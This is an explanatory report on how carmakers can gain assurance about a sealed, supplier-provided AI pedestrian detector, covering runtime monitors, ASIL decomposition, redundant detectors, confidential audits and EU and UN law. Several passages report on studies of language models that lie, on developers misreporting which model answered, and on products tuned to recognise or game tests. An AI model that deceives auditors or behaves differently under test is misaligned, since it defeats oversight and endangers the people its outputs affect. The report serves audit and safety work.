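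| False or overconfident | Another sensor has to report an object in the same place | A radar or lidar |
| Missed | Something else has to find the person | Another way of detecting people |

The checks further down the table are harder to carry out. A program can easily compare the detector's answers with one another, but it needs separate information about the road to tell whether they are correct.

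In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), Yang and Wang present FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), a framework that turns a safety rule into a small monitoring program. Engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time, and a tool generates the code. In the trial, the rule applied to anything a neural network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, and required the network's confidence score to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the network's computing time. It observes only inputs and outputs, so it would also work with a component whose internals are withheld.

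The trial used 200 simulated scenarios. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary ones. In the 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of them, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three images. In another, low sun made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor reacted because someone close to the car had vanished without leaving the area.

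With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be as low as about 79%. Yang and Wang calculate that the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run, even though none occurred in 100 runs. If a run lasts a minute, that is about two false alarms an hour, which would be tolerable for a monitor that only writes to a log but not for one that can apply the brakes.

The two failures that the monitor missed are more worrying. In both, the network confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the rules and propose a new rule against labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can enforce that rule because it stores each pedestrian's position. A monitor in a car would first have to recognise the pedestrian, which is what the carmaker bought the detector to do.

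A monitor can therefore be simpler than the detector only if an easier task is enough. A lidar can detect something solid in the car's path without determining whether it is a person, so it would catch the "statue". It would also make the car brake for an empty cardboard box, and it could not predict that a child on the pavement is about to step out.

### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 gives formal credit for this kind of architecture. In ASIL decomposition, the carmaker replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones, assigns them to independent elements, and may then lower their ASILs:

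| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | C and A, B and B, or D and QM |
| ASIL C | B and A, or C and QM |
| ASIL B | A and A, or B and QM |
| ASIL A | A and QM |

Engineers write the original level in brackets, so an element marked B(C) has ASIL B as its share of an ASIL C requirement. Each element must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. Sari and Reuss (2019) explain in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that both elements inherit the original ASIL if they are not sufficiently independent.

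The requirement on false braking is ASIL C. The carmaker could assign B(C) to the detector and A(C) to a radar that must confirm each detection. The supplier would then have to achieve ASIL B for a neural network, and nobody agrees on what that means. Assigning QM(C) to the detector and C(C) to the radar check suits an undisclosed component better, because the radar check carries the ASIL and can consist of conventional hardware and software. The detector still needs its ISO 21448 analysis.

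Yang and Wang suggest pairing a network that has an ASIL D function with an ASIL B monitor. By the table, the network would still need to meet ASIL B, and it could be rated QM only if the monitor met ASIL D. The FAME monitor also couldn't satisfy the requirement alone, as each element must, because it relies on the network's detections.

Companies often misapply the method. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), whose authors helped develop the standard, observes that some companies build systems from the bottom up by combining parts that already have ASILs. The method divides a requirement on a particular function, so two detectors with "ASIL B" on their data sheets do not add up to ASIL D. It addresses systematic failures, such as design errors, and doesn't relax the limits on random hardware failures.

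### A radar that confirms the camera

Suppose the car brakes hard only if the radar reports an object where the detector reports a person. The rate of false braking is then

rate of the detector's false alarms × share of them that the radar wrongly confirms

If the radar wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the detector's false alarms, the detector can raise 10⁻⁴ false alarms an hour and the car will still meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour. Demonstrating the detector's rate takes about 30,000 hours of driving without a false alarm, by the 3/p rule. Ten test cars, each driven eight hours a day, can complete those hours in just over a year.

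The carmaker also has to show that the radar confirms no more than one in 1,000 of the detector's false alarms, which takes about 3,000 false alarms with none confirmed. A detector that just meets its new limit would take 30 million hours to produce that many, so relying on ordinary driving saves no testing time. The carmaker has to provoke false alarms instead, for example with banners that show pictures of people. It can also insert invented false alarms at random moments in recorded radar data. For 95% confidence in the product of the two figures, it needs slightly stricter tests, with about 37,000 hours for the detector and 3,700 false alarms for the radar.

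Inserting false alarms at random takes little work, but it relies on the camera and radar going wrong at unrelated times. Dark shadows under motorway bridges might confuse the detector, and the bridges' steel might produce strong radar echoes. If a tenth of the detector's false alarms occur under bridges, and the radar confirms one in 20 of those, false braking rises to about 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, nearly six times the limit. The carmaker should therefore record where the detector's real false alarms happen, even if there are only a few dozen, and test the radar in those places.

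Requiring both sensors to agree also means that a miss by either one can prevent the car from braking for a real person. Assume that the detector misses one person in 10,000 and the radar misses one in 1,000, independently. Assume also that the radar reports an object that isn't there about once an hour for 3.6 seconds, or a thousandth of the time.

| Rule for hard braking | False braking | People missed |
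|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Detector and radar agree | Once in 10 million hours | 11 in 10,000 |
| Either is enough | About once an hour | 1 in 10 million |

The agreement rule meets the target for false braking but misses people 11 times as often as the carmaker's limit of one in 10,000 allows. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the same effect with networks analysing images from a driving simulator. A single network got 80.6% of objects right. The share that every network got right fell to 72.5% with two networks and 62.8% with five.

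False braking is ASIL C in the example, while missed pedestrians may be only QM, so a team that looked only at ASILs would accept more misses in exchange for less false braking and build a brake that protects fewer people. Adding a lidar and letting any two of the three sensors trigger the brakes would reduce the misses. But if the lidar reports phantom objects as often as the radar, their phantoms will coincide about once in 500 hours and brake the car even though the camera has detected nothing. A graded response is probably better. The car can warn the driver and brake gently when the detector alone reports a person, and brake hard once the radar confirms it.

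### Two detectors from competing suppliers

The carmaker could also reduce misses by buying another detector from a competitor of its supplier and treating a person as present if either detector reports one. If each misses a fraction p of people, the fraction that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the detectors always miss the same people. With p = 10⁻³:

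| Correlation r | People whom both detectors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 2,500 |

When p is small, the correlation r is close to the probability that one detector misses a person whom the other has missed. A correlation of 0.1 makes a joint miss about 100 times as likely as it would be if the detectors were independent, so the extra detector reduces misses by a factor of about ten instead of 1,000.

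Knight and Leveson tested whether separate development produces independent failures. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they failed independently. In two tests, eight versions failed at once.

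About half the faults occurred in more than one version. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to correct. They rejected the assumption that engineers can calculate the benefit of redundancy as if failures were independent, but they did not reject redundancy itself, and they limited their conclusion to this one program.

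Forty years later, AI coding agents from several developers wrote programs that failed together on the same task. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) obtained 48 versions that passed the acceptance tests. At least two failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected. Many versions calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting bad versions, since the worst one accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Nearly a third of the possible groups of three failed at least once, and the worst groups failed 419 times.

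The simulator study is closer to the carmaker's problem. Nagao and Machida compared 21 pairs of object detectors. Applied to their figures, the formula gives an approximate correlation of 0.2 for the two most different designs, FCOS and SSD, and 0.7 for two versions of the YOLO family. The errors include false detections as well as misses, and these small networks were wrong about nearly a fifth of objects. The correlation may be different for commercial detectors that rarely fail, but if it were 0.2, adding a competitor's detector would reduce misses only about fivefold.

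Most of the evidence on whether competing developers' AI models make the same errors concerns language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

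Voting may not help in such cases. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. The carmaker cannot use any of these figures as r in the formula, because they describe answers to questions rather than missed pedestrians. They do show that having different suppliers is weak evidence that components will make different mistakes.

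### Evidence of independence

Without knowing it, two competing suppliers may have fine-tuned the same public base model, bought street scenes from the same data company, or hired the same labelling firm. If that firm told its staff to skip anyone mostly hidden behind a parked car, both suppliers' detectors will have learned to ignore such people. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) therefore calls for a different type of model, different training data and a different development team for each redundant component.

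ISO 26262 requires an analysis of dependent failures before the carmaker can claim a split ASIL. For conventional parts, engineers look for shared power supplies, processors and design errors. Sari and Reuss extend the analysis to the technological shortcomings of sensors. For learned detectors, it has to cover at least these links:

| Possible shared cause | Example of a joint miss | Who can check |
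|---|---|---|
| Camera and windscreen | Dirt hides the person from both detectors | Carmaker |
| Training images | Neither supplier had wheelchair users at night | Suppliers |
| Base model | Both networks inherited the same weakness | Suppliers |
| Labelling | Both learned to ignore partly hidden people | Suppliers and the labelling firm |

The carmaker can fit a second camera so that the two components no longer share one, but it cannot examine the other three links because the suppliers withhold the relevant records. An undisclosed component is therefore harder to use in a redundant pair than alone, since the carmaker needs both suppliers to disclose facts about their data, and neither wants the other to see them.

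A supplier would be partly right to reply that its records are unnecessary because the carmaker has running copies of both detectors and can measure the correlation itself. The carmaker can replay 30,000 recorded encounters through both programs and count the joint misses. If there are none, the pair meets the limit of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, whatever the two training sets had in common. The test is also good at exposing dependence. Two detectors with p = 10⁻³ and r = 0.1 would jointly miss about three people in 30,000, whereas independent detectors with the same p would almost certainly have no joint misses.

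However, to confirm the joint miss rate of one in a million expected if the detectors fail independently, the carmaker would need three million encounters without a joint miss, as many as for a single sealed component with the same target. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates aviation needs. A car's limits are less strict, but the carmaker faces the same problem if it claims a lower joint miss rate than its tests have shown.

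Joint test results also hold only for the recorded conditions and the two versions tested. If both suppliers release a new version every three months, on different dates, the pair changes eight times a year. The carmaker has to repeat the test each time, even when its own supplier has changed nothing.

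## Arrange an inspection that keeps the supplier's secrets

Two suppliers who won't show each other their training records may still be willing to show them to an assessor. The assessor could look for shared causes of failure and report only its conclusion to the carmaker. A carmaker with one supplier can also have an assessor inspect the supplier's data requirements, training log or even weights. Before paying for an inspection, the carmaker should know what it could reveal that testing a running copy of the component could not.

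### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a system will overlook unusual failures and learn little about their causes. It calls for auditors to have white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

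An assessor who has the weights can calculate gradients, which show how much a small change to each number in an image would raise or lower the detector's confidence that a person is there. A program searching for the worst case can use the gradient to choose changes that make a miss more likely. A tester without the weights can only estimate the gradient. The simplest method is to change one number at a time. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, so one estimate by this method takes about 6.2 million queries, or 58 hours at 30 images a second. More efficient methods need fewer queries but give less accurate estimates. Many of the pixel patterns found this way would never occur on a road, so the assessor should restrict the search to changes a camera could record, such as haze or glare.

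Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes between the image and the list of people. An assessor can train a small program, called a probe, to look for a particular fact in them. Suppose the detector misses crouching people. If a probe can find them in the activations, the network probably registers them and then discards them, and a lower confidence threshold might help. If no probe can find them, the supplier probably has to retrain the network. Probes are imperfect, though, and a network may carry information that it never uses.

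Data lineage is the record of where each training image came from, who labelled it and which later versions used it. The assessor can combine it with the training records to count the wheelchair users pictured at night and look for test images that leaked into training.

### The evidence since 2024

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* mostly surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much each kind of access improves an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, because the results of black-box audits reflect how the system behaves in practice and this access carries less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when an auditor needs deeper access.

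In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the difference on three tasks by training auditing programs with varying amounts of access, data and computing power.

The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. With a reasonably large auditing program, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. The second task was to detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Auditors who saw only the final answer did no better than guessing, however much data they had, but each of several deeper levels of access helped.

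The third task was to detect lies by four large language models, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, the auditing programs scored 0.90. They scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations of one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added almost nothing. But on kinds of lie that the programs had not trained on, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lie deeper access made the result worse.

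None of these models was an object detector, and the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs. Still, estimating a miss rate resembles the first task, since a miss rate is an average over outputs. A carmaker that wants a better estimate should ask for more scenes before asking for activations. Deeper access is more useful for finding causes and catching a supplier who misreports results. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), which tested audit reports with evidence from inside a small language model, explicitly does not claim that white-box access improves audits in general.

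### Keeping the tests secret too

The assessor also needs to keep its test secret. The supplier could train its next version on any test images it sees, and even a list of the measurements may be enough for it to tune the product to the test. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They find that most proposals for confidential audits protect only the developer.

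Software in some Volkswagen cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to recognise an official emissions test, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that this would have been harder if Volkswagen had not known the test procedure in such detail. An AI developer that hosts its own model wouldn't need such software to recognise a test, because it can usually see which queries come from the evaluator. The carmaker testing the sealed detector can keep the supplier from seeing its queries by running the detector on its own computers with no network connection.

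Suppliers can fairly reply that they know best where to look for weaknesses. After one outside audit, the AI company Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. The carmaker can get some of that help by discussing test categories, such as dusk or crouching, with the supplier while keeping the test images to itself.

### Five arrangements

| Arrangement | What the assessor learns | What the supplier learns about the tests | What the parties have to trust | Main cost |
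|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disclosure agreement | Contents of the documents, data or code it receives | Nothing, if the assessor tests elsewhere | The assessor's discretion and security | Negotiation and fees |
| Reading on the supplier's premises | The same, but it keeps no copies | Possibly every query | The supplier's computers | Days on site |
| Deposit with a trustee | Nothing until an agreed event | Nothing | The trustee's security and neutrality | Checking that the deposit is complete |
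| Protected hardware | The result | The result | The chip's maker and the audit program | Slower computing, engineering work |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a stated result is true | All the tests, if the supplier runs them | The cryptography and the checking program | Roughly 40 to 90 times the computing |

A non-disclosure agreement needs no technology, but negotiating one may be slow. In the Adelard sensor study, negotiations for a few thousand lines of code took months. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses, training and conflict-of-interest rules already protect sensitive records. They add that because competitors try to recruit a developer's own staff, those staff may be a greater risk than auditors.

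The agreement should list what the assessor may tell the carmaker. A good place to draw the line is between how the component behaves and why. The assessor must be free to report that the detector often misses wheelchair users at night, but needn't reveal that the supplier had only 14 pictures of them or where those pictures came from.

If the supplier won't let copies of its files leave the building, the assessor can read them there. Casper and colleagues compare this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team, under a stricter agreement. But the supplier owns the computers, so it can record what the assessor searches for, and the assessor has to make sure that the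 files on the screen belong to the product the carmaker is buying.

Casper and colleagues also describe a remote version, in which the assessor sends analysis programs to the supplier and gets the results back without being able to copy the model. Somebody has to screen the results, because some harmless-looking outputs, such as weights multiplied by activations, can let the recipient reconstruct the model.

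The supplier can also deposit its code, weights and training records with a trustee, who releases them only after an agreed event, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or a fatal accident. Otherwise, an investigator three years after a crash may find that the supplier has deleted the version involved. The deposit is of little use until somebody has checked it, ideally by building the program from the deposited files and comparing it with the delivered one. Retraining from the deposited data is a weaker check because training often involves random steps and rarely reproduces the same weights.

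A trustee could also take a more active part. Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary who sees both the model and the tests and passes on only what each side needs. They expect developers to resist this arrangement because it would reduce developers' control over the evaluation.

### An audit inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit around this feature. Applied to the pedestrian detector, it could work like this:

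1. The supplier commits to the model by publishing its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The assessor does the same for the test images and the scoring program.
2. The chip attests the environment. It measures the software that has started in the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip. Both sides check the signature, and check that the measurement matches a published program they have examined. Only then do they send their files, encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
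3. The enclave checks the hashes and runs the agreed tests. It keeps the model and the scoring program in a sandbox, so that neither can interfere with the rest.
4. The enclave releases only the result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the images and the scoring program.

The supplier might worry that the assessor's scoring program could leak the weights through its result. A strict output format prevents this. If the enclave may release only 12 miss rates of three digits each, the result carries at most about 120 bits, whereas a network with ten million 8-bit weights holds 80 million bits.

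Schnabl and colleagues tested a language model with eight billion parameters in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor. Running it there cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with $2.61 on ordinary processors and $0.12 on a graphics processor. It was also about 100 times slower than on the graphics processor. They expect about a fivefold overhead with graphics processors that support enclaves. At that rate, ten computers could replay the carmaker's 83 hours of recorded encounters in under two days.

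The tests used only standard question sets, but the scoring program inside the enclave could also use gradients or count images in the training data. The assessor could then get most of the benefits of deeper access without seeing the model.

Everyone has to trust the chip's maker. Running the audit on chips from several makers gives better assurance that the result is genuine, but a single flawed chip could then leak the model. Physical access is another weakness. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for its H100 processor. The enclave should therefore be in a neutral data centre, not in either party's building.

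### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier show a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights but hides them. It then runs the model and turns every step into equations that hold only if the arithmetic was done correctly.

The checker can test the calculation without repeating it, because the method encodes the steps as curves, and two different curves of this kind meet at very few points. Two different straight lines, for example, cross at most once, so if the checker picks one of a billion points at random, a supplier with a false line has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. Random numbers mixed into the supplier's answers keep them from revealing anything about the weights.

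Such proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) called them impractical for production and cited 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which proves that a reply came from a committed model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on a 400-billion-parameter model. FlashProve averages about nine seconds on the same model.

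Other recent systems make different compromises. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) hides the parameters of a much smaller model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves longer texts but does not hide the weights completely. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to leave the provider's normal software unchanged. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds by letting the checker see a sample of the weights and activations, and compares this with an older system, zkLLM. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's speed.

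| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds, without a graphics processor | Yes | Solberg |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | Yes, but not the architecture | Help Net Security |
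| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds | Partly; proof of secrecy unfinished | Song |

These are all language models, and most are far larger than a pedestrian detector, so the main obstacle is now the number of images rather than the size of the model. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and a FlashProve proof takes 72 to 94 times as long. If a detector's proofs had a similar overhead, 83 hours of recordings would take ten computers two to five weeks. Sable would also be unsuitable for a secret model, because about 19,000 of its proofs together reveal the weights, and the carmaker has 30,000 encounters to test.

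FlashProve and Sable prove statements about a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and this version can behave differently from the original. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's version at every position. The carmaker can avoid the problem by installing the whole-number version in the car, where the network often has to run in a compressed form anyway.

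Proofs about training are less advanced. They could eventually show that a supplier trained the committed weights on a committed set of images. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its proving times are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial data.

For now, a carmaker with a running copy of the detector gains little from a proof of its answers, since the carmaker can run the tests itself and keep the test images secret. The supplier has to see those images to make a proof. If the assessor shares them only after the supplier has committed to its weights, the supplier can't tune that version to the images, but the assessor needs new images for the next version. Proofs are more useful for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where the buyer can't otherwise tell which model answered.

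### From a proven property to safety

A supplier could give a valid proof that its committed detector found every person in 30,000 agreed encounters. The car would still be dangerous if the detector missed one person in five on wet nights and the agreed encounters left those nights out.

Proofs about training data have the same gap. A supplier could prove that 5,000 of its training images are labeled "wheelchair user", but the proof can't show that the images contain wheelchair users or that 5,000 are enough. Better cryptography won't solve either problem. Somebody has to look at a sample of the images, and the hazard analysis and safety case need an argument for why the proven property makes the car safe enough.

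### Tie the inspected version to the shipped one

An inspection is useful only if the supplier ships the model that was inspected. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that discloses nothing about the model. This helps honest companies avoid mixing up versions, but a dishonest company could put an old identifier on a new model. A hash that the assessor calculates is harder to misuse.

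The hash has to cover more than the weights. If the supplier raises the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, the detector misses more people even though the weights stay the same. The hashed package should therefore also include all the settings and the program that prepares the images. If the supplier encrypts the files with a different key for each car, the encrypted files will have different hashes even when the detectors are identical, so the car's processor should calculate the hash after decryption.

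The supplier may also compress the model after the inspection. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, an enclave can compress the model and sign a statement that the compressed file came from the original. They suggest that auditing the compressed model can then replace auditing the full one. This calls for caution, because the signed statement doesn't prove that the two models behave alike. In their results, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly and the uncompressed one 58.9%, although the two runs also differed in the length of text the model could consider.

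The car can check the hash each time it starts. If the hash doesn't match, the car can switch off automatic braking and warn the driver. It should also save the hash with every record of automatic braking. Schnabl and colleagues describe how the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to show that the model driving at the time of an accident had passed its audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The assessor should therefore name the hash, the lens and the operating domain in the report on the detector. The contract should bar the supplier from sending an update to customers' cars until the assessor has added the new hash to the report.

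## Use the disclosure that the law requires

A supplier that refuses every kind of confidential inspection may still have to disclose something by law. How much it must disclose depends on where its detector is used, because European rules differ for traffic lights, warehouse robots and cars. For cars, the buyer has almost no legal right of its own to information before the product goes on sale.

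### Suppliers' duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI safety components in some regulated products, and AI for certain listed uses, such as safety components in road traffic management. If a traffic light manufacturer buys a pedestrian detector that keeps cars at red while someone is still crossing, the manufacturer becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system and must document the system and show that it complies with the Act.

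Article 25 covers the manufacturer's dealings with its supplier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave the key paragraphs their current wording in July 2026. Under paragraph 4, the provider and the supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. Since July, the Act has listed breaches of this duty among those that can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

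The paragraph doesn't list any documents, but the traffic-light manufacturer can work out a list from its own duties. Its technical documentation has to describe where the training images came from, how the supplier selected and labelled them, and how the system performed in tests. The manufacturer can't write that description without the supplier's help, which is a strong argument that the information is necessary. The Act also protects trade secrets, so the supplier can probably describe its images without handing them over.

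Paragraph 2 covers a buyer that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by putting a shopper-counting detector into a traffic light. The original supplier must then provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties are the closest equivalent in the Act to the evidence package that a careful buyer would require by contract. But they do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A buyer should check the data sheet for that restriction before building anything around the product.

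The EU has postponed these duties on high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including the traffic light, and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. If at least one unit of a system was put on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type stay exempt until the system's design changes significantly. Retraining the detector might count as such a change, but the regulation doesn't settle the point.

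### Documentation for general-purpose models

The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the developer has to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include:

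- the tasks the model is meant for, and the acceptable-use policy
- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated them

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

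The pedestrian detector does one job, so it isn't a general-purpose model, but its supplier may have built it by fine-tuning one. If so, the supplier could ask that model's developer for the Annex XII documents. These would help establish whether two competing products share a base model, which matters when detectors are used for redundancy. They would be much less use for a safety case, because Annex XII doesn't require error rates, results by subgroup or a list of conditions in which the model fails. The carmaker gets the model through the supplier, so its contract should require the supplier to pass the documents on.

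### Cars, aircraft and the UN rules

A carmaker cannot rely on Article 25 of the AI Act to get information from its supplier. The Act divides regulated products into two lists, and cars and aircraft are on the one called Section B. Only a few articles apply directly to high-risk AI in those products. They cover classification, real-world testing and the amendment of other laws, and Article 25 is not among them.

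The EU chose this arrangement because both sectors already have their own approval authorities and technical rules. When the European Commission writes new rules for them, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The July amendments extended that duty to seven more articles of the civil aviation regulation. EASA's rules on learning assurance will therefore mostly determine what an aircraft maker can obtain from a supplier.

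Cars in Europe need type approval, which largely follows regulations that countries negotiate at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars, including for pedestrians. A technical service, a testing organisation that works for the approval authority, runs track tests on the finished car and checks the carmaker's safety documentation.

That documentation has two parts. The carmaker submits a formal package, which explains the system's functions, its safety concept and the outline of its software. It keeps the more sensitive analyses but must make them available for inspection. This works well for the carmaker's own secrets but badly for a supplier's, because the carmaker can't produce a file it has never received. The supply contract should therefore let the technical service inspect the supplier's files at the supplier's premises.

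UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the carmaker to show auditors that it manages safety throughout development and use. The carmaker must also have arrangements with its suppliers, such as contracts, clear interfaces and quality systems, to ensure that their safety management meets corresponding requirements. An auditor can reject a carmaker that knows nothing about how its detector supplier works. That gives the carmaker a good argument in negotiations, but the regulation gives it no power over the supplier.

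In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal safety standards, and no authority approves a car before sale. The standards mostly specify how the finished vehicle must perform. A carmaker could therefore sell a car with the sealed detector without anyone outside the two companies having seen a document about it. Once a car is on sale, NHTSA, the road-safety agency, can buy and test it, demand records when it investigates a suspected defect, and order a recall. After a crash, the injured person's lawyers can demand documents from the carmaker and subpoena a supplier they haven't sued.

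The contrast with Europe is smaller than it looks. European authorities check the car earlier, but UN approval of an emergency braking system doesn't require anyone to examine the network's weights or count its training images.

### Learned safety components in machinery

Suppose a manufacturer fits the detector to a warehouse robot that stops when somebody comes near. From 20 January 2027, the robot falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Most machine makers can assess their own products, but a notified body has to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in.

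*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act defines "self-evolving". (Homologation is official approval.) The term could cover any software that developed its behaviour through training, or only software that keeps learning after delivery. On the second reading, a frozen detector would not need a notified body on this ground. The robot maker should settle the question early, because notified bodies with the right expertise may be scarce.

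The manufacturer can choose between three routes. In a type examination, the notified body examines a sample of the product and its documentation. Under full quality assurance, it assesses the manufacturer's quality system. In unit verification, it examines each individual machine. A type examination looks like the best choice for a robot with a sealed detector, since the assessor focuses on the product rather than the organisation.

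For machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical documentation must describe the system's capabilities and limitations, and the data, development and testing behind it. The manufacturer has to provide source code or programming logic only when a national authority gives reasons for needing it to check compliance. Whether a network's weights count as programming logic is debatable.

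The route also determines who has to provide the documentation. If the supplier sells the detector separately as a safety component, the supplier is legally the manufacturer and has to satisfy the notified body itself. If the robot maker builds the detector into its own system, the robot maker has to produce the documentation. A buyer with an uncooperative supplier should therefore prefer a detector that the supplier has already put through assessment as a safety component, provided that the assessed use matches the buyer's.

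Locherer and colleagues describe a procedure in which the notified body also applies part of Annex VII of the AI Act. That part gives the assessor access to the training, validation and test data where relevant, and to the model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed. This order suits the pedestrian detector too, because its data records are more useful than its weights.

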